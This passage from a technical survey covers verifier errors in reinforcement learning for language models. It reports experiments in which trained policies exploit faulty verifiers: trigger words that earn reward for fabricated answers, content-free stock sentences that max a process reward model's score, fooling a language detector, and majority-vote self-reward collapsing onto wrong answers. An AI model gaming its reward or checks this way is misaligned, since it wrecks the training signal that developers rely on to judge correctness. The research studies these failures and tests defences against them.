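| J | 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average reward, right answer | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average reward, wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Right answer minus group average | +0.5 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Wrong answer minus group average | −0.5 | −0.35 | +0.05 |

The mildly noisy verifier gives 70% of the perfect signal. The misleading one makes wrong answers slightly more likely with each update, on average.

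GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancelled CORA's shrinking weight on consistency. The division doesn't cancel $J$, because random errors add their own variation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by $J/\tilde\sigma$, where $\tilde\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ and $\mu = \rho^+ + Jp$. For the mildly noisy verifier this difference is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect one.

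Verifier noise hurts training more on hard questions. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the mildly noisy verifier reduces the difference from 4.59 to 2.05, and about 70% of the responses it accepts are wrong. Training still moves the model toward right answers, because the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

### The "Rate or Fate?" model

Rad and colleagues use this result to predict where training ends up. They take one question at a time and group the possible responses into types, such as the usual ways of solving it and the usual mistakes. GRPO makes types with above-average rewards more common and the others rarer. Biologists describe competing species with the same kind of equation, called a replicator equation. With one right type and one wrong type, the share of wrong responses $w$ changes as

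$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Apart from J and the minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong responses die out if J is above zero and take over if J is below zero. If J is exactly zero, there is no systematic change.

The last two factors make learning slow when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. With the mildly noisy verifier, progress is about 19 times slower at 5% accuracy than at 50%. When there are several types of right response, the one that starts out most common displaces the others, while the wrong types become closer to equally common.

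The paper's title refers to its main conclusion, that errors change the rate of learning but not its fate as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. This depends on several assumptions:

- Errors depend only on whether the answer is right.
- The policy already gives some right answers, since training can't make a type more common if it never appears.
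- Updates are small and follow the average over many responses, so luck within a group doesn't matter.
- Learning one question doesn't affect the others.
- Nothing penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the outcomes of the unit tests. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training. These are the results afterwards:

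| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The change in accuracy switches sign at J = 0, as predicted. The formula also predicts that accuracy should change much more slowly at a J of −0.1 than at 0.3, yet in the last row, a J of −0.1 eliminated almost all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer responses that hit the length limit and earn no reward, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

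In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to its prediction about late training, but that prediction is that errors die out faster when there are no false negatives, which would make false negatives more harmful. The formula explains the result early in training. For a question the model solves 12.8% of the time, $J/\tilde\sigma$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In the false-positive case, 83% of the accepted responses are wrong. Above 50% accuracy, $J/\tilde\sigma$ is lower with only false negatives. So if the formula is right, the paper's warning that false positives are "especially dangerous" applies mainly to questions the model usually gets wrong.

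### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report the best-known evidence that training tolerates noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and flipped all the rewards for a random share of the questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. They used PPO, an older algorithm that predicts the reward with a second network instead of using a group average as GRPO does.

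Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions gives a J of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. Training failed when the rewards for 50% of the questions were flipped, which makes J zero.

A loss of four points looks tiny next to a gain of 67, but most of that gain doesn't require checking answers at all. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for stock phrases such as "First I need to", whether or not the answer was right, and accuracy peaked at 70.2%. Accurate rewards were therefore worth only 5.6 points more than rewarding phrases, and flipping 40% of the questions lost 3.8 of those points. (All of these are the best scores reached during training, which flatters unstable runs. Accuracy with the phrase reward later fell, because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space.)

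The results cover 150 steps of 128 questions, or about 19,200 of the 57,000 in the dataset, so each question's flip probably affected the model only once. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the verifier repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same question.

Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4, where the replicator model predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning. This could matter because a weak model gives few right answers, so most of its rewards go to wrong ones. With only four responses per question, random variation may then outweigh a small average signal. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

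It also matters whether the errors affect whole groups or single responses. In coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues, as described by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of a noise-free run, but flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to do little more than slow learning. They may do more harm in GRPO partly because flipping a whole group of right answers leaves all the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. If the verifier rejects one of eight right answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

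The amount of error that training tolerates from a learned verifier seems to vary by task. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions using reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate at identifying the more helpful response. Half of the responses were the better one of a pair, so these accuracies correspond to a J of about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The 85% model produced only slightly better results than the 75% model, but much better ones than the 65% model. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

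### Does more training close the gap?

The coding experiments can't settle whether noise changes only the rate of learning, because noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final outcome. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the idea more directly, with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. Models trained with noisy rewards remained less accurate than those trained with accurate rewards, even with many more responses per question. This is evidence against using more compute to make up for noise, though the theory requires longer training, which isn't quite the same as more responses per question.

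Regularisation can also make the loss permanent. If GRPO includes its optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model (usually the model before training), training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a noisy reward pulls less hard. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise then strictly lowers the final accuracy, assuming J is positive. In their model, accuracy after each round of training depends on accuracy in the round before:

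$$p_{k+1} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{J}{\beta_{\text{KL}}\,\tilde\sigma_k}\right)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the reference model's accuracy, $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\tilde\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in round $k$. (The full formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

Suppose the reference model gets a question right 30% of the time. At a penalty strength of 1, trained accuracy settles near 100% with a perfect verifier but at about 64% with the mildly noisy one. At a strength of 0.1, accuracy ends above 99.99% with either verifier. So the theorem guarantees some loss, but that loss may be too small to notice when the penalty is weak.

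Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by anywhere from 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which had a fixed training budget and a penalty for drift. Those experiments also left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on the size of an update. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline's score by about 6 points, so noise may not account for all of the loss.

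### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the training signal can be corrected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections.

The backward correction recovers the true reward on average, by solving the first formula in this section for $r^*$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

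With the mildly noisy verifier, the corrected reward is 1.286 for an accepted response and −0.143 for a rejected one. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. Calculating these rewards requires knowing both error rates. The correction also becomes unstable when J is small, because the rewards for acceptance and rejection differ by 1/J. If J is 0.05, one mistaken acceptance raises the reward by 20.

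The forward correction changes how much each response counts in the update and needs only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. Accepted responses get a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones get $\rho^- - 1$. If the false negative rate is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 0.1, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then get 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. The policy therefore moves away from wrong answers, but the signal is still weaker by a factor of J. The correction doesn't require the false positive rate because that rate affects only the strength of the signal.

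Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation. Otherwise, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo the backward correction completely. If the error rates are the same for every question, the backward correction only multiplies each reward's difference from the group average by 1/J. This scaling can help when training time is limited or drift is penalised, but it adds no information about which answers are right.

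Estimating the false negative rate takes fairly little compute. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues have a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule rejects. In a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gains were smaller (1.2 to 2.8 points). El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples, and their correction added up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. With artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B even did better when trained with their correction than when trained without noise, so the correction may sometimes help for reasons unrelated to the errors.

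### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that random flips are a poor model of real errors. Automatic checkers usually follow fixed rules, so a checker with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made from wrong answers that the same model had written. Earlier work with these labels had found a loss of less than 5 points on MATH-500. But when Zhu and Kang checked the labels with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and some manual review, they found that at least 16% were actually right. With those removed, the loss was 9 points. Across all five maths benchmarks, the average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

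Training only on wrong labels was no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the right format. It also left the model able to solve fewer problems, given several attempts, than it could before training. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the right ones, because the wrong labels matched answers it already tended to give.

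The theory of random errors misses this because J can be positive overall and negative on particular questions. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to every question 30% of the time, one popular mistake 50% of the time, and other wrong answers 20% of the time. Half of the questions have a correct key, and the other half have the popular mistake as the key:

| | Correct key | Popular mistake as key | All questions |
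| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| False negative rate | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| J | 1 | −0.71 | 0.14 |

Half of the questions train the model towards its most common mistake, even though the overall J suggests slow progress. A backward correction based on the overall rates would multiply the signal by seven on every question, including those with a wrong answer key. The forward correction doesn't distinguish those questions either, because it gives all rejected answers the same weight. Using a separate error rate for each question would help, but knowing that a question's false negative rate is 1 amounts to knowing that its key is wrong.

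Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with 50% wrong labels. It did about as well as ordinary GRPO and scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean labels, even though the correction used the true error rates, as Gupta and Joshi note.

Mistakes by human annotators did similar damage. Zhu and Kang examined 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 62% had errors. Training on the original versions gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on corrected ones, across five models.

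*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a wrong label can influence training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it. This helps explain why a model's own mistakes make harmful labels. It fits less neatly with Zhu and Kang's finding that accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model when they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key. Few answers could have matched those numbers, but a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, so a few chance matches may have driven the training.

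### Tests that accept the same wrong programs every time

A verifier that makes the same errors every time doesn't always do visible harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment using the real unit tests from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. The main analyses were preregistered, meaning they were planned before the data existed. The tests are leaky, meaning they consistently accept certain wrong programs.

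The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks in two versions, one using the original tests for the reward and the other using a much larger set of about 105 extra tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points, within the planned limit of 1.5. This is reassuring, but training improved the model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either version, so there was little improvement for the leaks to undo.

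In an audit of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, only about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, so not all of the extra reward went to bad code.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed about the same throughout training. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and the leaky tests failed to discourage them. When a right program and an accepted wrong one are in the same group, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. The exception is groups in which every accepted program fails the extra tests. These groups made up 11.9% of those with at least one accepted program, and they could push the model towards wrong code over a longer run.

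It is fairly easy to predict where this will happen. The experiment sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of such programs among those rewarded during training.

Errors like these also mean that a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will eliminate wrong answers. Suppose a policy's responses to a question are 20% right and always accepted, 30% wrong but always accepted, and 50% wrong and always rejected. The false positive rate is 30/80, so J is 0.625, and the two-type model predicts that accuracy will reach 100%. But the first two types receive the same reward. Once training has removed the rejected responses, the best outcome to expect is 40% accuracy, with the other two types still in their 2:3 ratio. If the most common accepted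 type displaces the rest, as the replicator model predicts for right answers, accuracy falls to zero. By then, J has also fallen to zero, because the verifier accepts every wrong answer that remains.

### Which assumptions a consistency verifier breaks

A learned consistency verifier is much closer to this last example than to a random flip. A trained classifier like CORA's normally scores a response based on its content and gives the same response the same score every time. If a wrong answer has reasoning that clearly supports it, the classifier will keep accepting it, and more samples won't average the error away.

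The verifier's error rates also depend on the policy, as seen in the low J after training with Lin and colleagues' consistency penalty. They probably vary between questions too, since some questions have a tempting mistake that is easy to argue for. A positive J measured once, over all questions, is therefore weak evidence of how training will turn out.

The corrections don't solve this problem because they require error rates measured against correct answers, so someone still has to supply an answer key for at least a sample of questions. The values of J calculated earlier for consistency checks were often close to zero. Dividing by a J of 0.05 multiplies the signal by 20, along with any error in the estimate, and a small sample may not show whether J is positive.

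In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the observations available during training are, in general, not enough to detect which wrong answers the verifier accepts, or to guarantee that these become rarer without right answers becoming rarer too. They propose auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the training signal. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correctness, but auditing requires outside knowledge of the right answers, which a consistency score is supposed to make unnecessary.

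## When does training learn to satisfy the verifier with wrong answers?

A false positive can start out rare and become common, because the policy learns to write the kind of response that the verifier wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable when it depends on some property of the response, known as the trigger, that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The trigger could be a word, a layout or a style of argument.

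GRPO can only reinforce a trigger that already appears in the policy's responses. If 5% of responses contain it, about 19% of groups of four include at least one. If only 0.01% contain it, that falls to about one group in 2,500. The trigger must also raise the reward. A response that contains it gets a reward of 1, while any other response gets 1 only if it is right. The trigger therefore adds 0.8 to the average reward when the policy is right 20% of the time, but only 0.1 when it is right 90% of the time.

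### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact checker and inserted one kind of error at a time, so they always knew which rewards were wrong. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new questions per step. The table shows accuracy on 500 further questions, in percent:

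| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing word A | 64.3 | 54.3 |
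| Accepts any response containing word B | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random verifier errors mostly slowed training, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The policies also learned to avoid predictable false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

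Training can exploit the errors in the last three rows. By about step 50, the verifier that allowed near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all responses then received a reward of 1, which left no differences for GRPO to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Word A had a similar effect. It tends to appear in ordinary worked solutions, so the policy added the word and kept doing the arithmetic. Word B tends to appear in a style of answer where the model makes up its result. Training reinforced the whole style, and the model lost its ability to do the task.

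The initial error rate doesn't explain these differences. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only those above the true answer or only those below it. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range systematically pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

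### Which triggers spread

To find out what separates word A from word B, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured its frequency before training and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. A phrase that appears only in the two right answers therefore has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears in one right and one wrong answer has 0.

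Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that go with right answers spread and cause a plateau, while those that go with wrong answers cause a collapse if they are common but die out if they are rarer, because right answers without the phrase also earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a loss that follows the product of the two factors. The four examples seem less orderly than that, since roughly doubling the frequency turned a harmless phrase into a disastrous one. All the phrases had a frequency between 5% and 15%, so the experiment doesn't cover very rare ones.

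Results from another model provide a simple check on how much the frequency of word B matters. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote word B during training, and it learned about as well as it did with an exact verifier.

An error that doesn't always occur is less dangerous. When the verifier accepted word B only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy ignored the trigger. A likely reason is that a wrong answer with the trigger then earns only 0.8 or 0.5 on average, so being right still pays more once the policy can do it reliably. (Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage. But that measure uses the true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the verifier makes the error.)

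For a consistency classifier, the trigger would be reasoning that supports the answer. This is already common: 83.5% of responses in Cao and colleagues' PuzzleVQA sample had it after ordinary GRPO. By analogy, training on consistency alone should lead to a plateau if consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, and could lead to something worse if they aren't. The consistency rewards described earlier don't test this, because their designers combined them with a correctness reward.

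### Using a trusted check some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact one on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. With word B, that schedule only slightly postponed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check on every second step.

In most cases, the policy kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier therefore accepted everything and provided no training signal, so the model learned only from the trusted steps. This works well if a trusted check exists and its only drawback is the resources it takes to run. However, the faulty verifier's score remains useless after training, even though the model's answers have improved.

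Real verifiers show a similar pattern, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies. In one study, a language model judged maths answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. Another study gave judges eight artificial biases. The policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. By contrast, the survey classes the leaky unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* as errors that a policy can't exploit. Each programming task had its own leaks, so passing one task's tests with wrong code probably taught the policy little about the others. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, though, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

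### A rising score with almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues looked for weaknesses in a process reward model by using its score as the only reward when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only a stock sentence announcing that it would solve the problem. That verifier looks for the first wrong step, and this response has none because it contains no mathematics.

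To see what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's responses to problems from AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics. These are the average scores:

| Responses | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 43% of that gain (0.169), which is good evidence that much of it came from wording. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores of Skywork's larger model, so a verifier can look insensitive to style until a policy is trained against it.

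Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but accuracy on the training problems was close to zero, so it can't reflect many more right answers. It could come from features that rephrasing doesn't change, such as length, the number of steps or the general shape of a solution. They don't report how rephrasing affects the untrained policy's responses, which would show how much of the drop comes from rephrasing alone.

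The policy was also so small that it could solve almost no AIME problems, so training rarely had right answers to reinforce. The paper has no run with an ordinary correctness reward for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the score can rise without correctness, but not how often this happens when the policy can do the task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a similar result on much easier problems, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% after training on a process reward model's score. Using the process reward model only when every response in a group was wrong avoided this.

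### Training the verifier against an opponent

One remedy is to look for the verifier's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) sets up a game between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy, the generator, takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to turn it into a convincing mistake. The other, the process reward model, judges whether the step is correct.

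| What happens | Generator's reward | Process reward model's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong step, accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, rejected | 0 | +1 |
| Step still correct, accepted | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, rejected | −1 | −1 |

An automatic comparison with the original solution determines whether the step is really wrong. The generator and the process reward model take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect earlier kinds of errors. In one dice problem, the generator's mistakes progressed from miscounting the odd faces to taking a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

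Juneja and colleagues first used the result to guide four larger models on five maths benchmarks, choosing among up to five candidates for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best process reward model trained on a fixed dataset. Averaging the paper's individual scores gives a smaller but still consistent gain of 2.3 points.

They then used it as a reward in GRPO for Gemma-3-12B, which had started at 76.8% on MATH-500. These are the accuracies after training, in percent:

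| Benchmark | Correctness reward | Standard process reward model | Adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| JEEBench (entrance-exam questions) | 48.2 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0 | 43.2 | 48.0 |

Training with either process reward model worked better than rewarding right answers alone, the opposite of what happened with Tiwari and colleagues' policy. The policy here was larger and could already solve most MATH-500 problems, so right answers were plentiful, which may matter as much as the adversarial training.

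The game also doesn't train the verifier to reject the empty but error-free text that fooled Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The generator earns a reward only for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts, and loses a point if the step is still correct, so it isn't rewarded for producing such text. Juneja and colleagues found that the trained verifier also accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. They suspect that their generator was too weak to invent such mistakes.

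A related study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that retraining a judge on known triggers cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search then found triggers that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### When the policy's own majority sets the answer

A policy can also supply its own reward, as in TTRL, which rewards a response for matching its group's majority answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it did as well as a model trained with the answer key, and sometimes better. Later, its accuracy on new problems fell while the reward kept rising.

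They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses that get the same reward as they would from the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs it fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. The discounted coat from earlier, with a right answer of £50, shows how this can happen:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses saying £48 | 2 | 7 |
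| Responses saying £50 | 1 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers, all different | 5 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Reward accuracy | 5/8 | 0/8 |

The majority answer is wrong in both columns. Early on, most rewards are still right, because the five scattered answers correctly earn nothing. As the model settles on £48, its reward rises and its accuracy disappears. Early measurements can look good for this reason. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 92% of the rewards were right at the start of training, although only 37% of the majority answers were.

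He and colleagues explain the settling with a short calculation. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best response to one round of this reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, is a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.54, then 0.76, 0.90 and 0.96. Actual training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is most plausible with many responses per question.

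Tuning didn't prevent the decline. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of responses for five rewards based on the model's confidence or agreement with itself. Results eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition. He et al. place CoVo, which rewards agreement between reasoning steps and answers, in the same family as these rewards, but they did not test it.

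### Why small training sets are safer

Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, reward rose while accuracy fell. Even training on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were mostly wrong did no visible harm, and scores on two other benchmarks improved. The model became more certain of its wrong answers to those problems but changed little elsewhere.

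Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. In his simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one answer to problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term $u_i$ is specific to problem $i$, while $v$ is shared by all the problems and could represent a general preference for some answer or format, with strength $\lambda$. Each problem receives $1/N$ of the training signal, so with more problems, the model takes longer to settle on a separate answer for each one. The shared term receives signal from every problem, so adding problems doesn't slow its growth. If it grows large enough before the model settles on separate answers, it leads the model to give the same answer to every problem.

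For groups of three responses, the average push towards the preferred answer is $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is that answer's probability. The push is strongest, at $F^\star \approx 0.096$, when $p$ is about 0.79. Combined with a constant from Ding's simulations, the theory puts the critical number of problems at

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^\star/F)}$$

with $F$ taken at the start of training. If $p$ starts at 0.62 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, collapse begins at about 500 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers this to about 120, while starting at a $p$ of 0.75 raises it to about 10,000. Above 0.79, the simplified model never collapses. (These values of $\lambda$ are only illustrations.)

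In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which supports the mechanism. But the theory predicted which runs would collapse no better than always predicting collapse. Ding also tested a bonus for varied answers across a batch, which stopped the model from giving one answer to everything. The collapse then took another shared form, and accuracy still suffered.

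### A small amount of outside information

Methods that only stabilise training can't correct a shared mistake, because the votes contain no sign that it is a mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe three studies that add information from outside the votes.

One study obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. Popular mistakes may be concentrated in some problems, in which case a random choice would mostly pick problems where the vote was already right or harmless.

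Another study used an unreliable verifier to weight the votes. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were right, but training on the weighted vote beat training on the plain majority in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that the same verifier rejected made training worse. Suppose ten responses correctly give £50, five give £48 and one gives £32, and the verifier accepts only the £32 response. If the rest are discarded, £32 wins. If an accepted response counts as three votes, £50 still wins with 10 votes, against 5 for £48 and 3 for £32. The same extra weight can change the result when the vote is close, which is where a weak verifier is most likely to be useful.

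In the third study, the majority answer earned a reward only if Lean verified a proof of it. Across nine benchmarks, the results matched training with an answer key for all three models, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56 for one of them. The method depends on translating each problem into Lean correctly, which limits it to mathematics for now.

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect when this kind of training is going wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which average accuracy stayed level or rose while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones.

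### Self-Trained Verification

A verifier can also mislead a model without any training, when the model revises its answer in response to feedback. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, a verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the model tried again, for up to 20 rounds. When the verifier was untrained, the scores it gave rose from round to round while accuracy stalled.

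Their method uses the fact that mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. Two copies of the same model review each attempt. The teacher sees a reference solution and the student does not. The student writes its own feedback, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the teacher. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda L_{\text{verdict}}$$

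The imitation loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities. The verdict part uses reinforcement learning to reward the student for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. After training, the student works without the reference solution.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier on maths problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solves. On those it solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy after the final round was 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for an untrained verifier. On those it had never solved in 32 attempts, the trained verifier reached 5.5%, up to twice the untrained figure. The science results were more striking:

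| | Never solved before | Solved less than 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of the trained verifier's acceptances were also right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's written feedback didn't help, and training on verdicts alone helped only slightly. Even when Wu and Raghunathan supplied the true verdicts, the trained verifier's comments added 3.2 points over the untrained verifier's on the easier group of maths problems.

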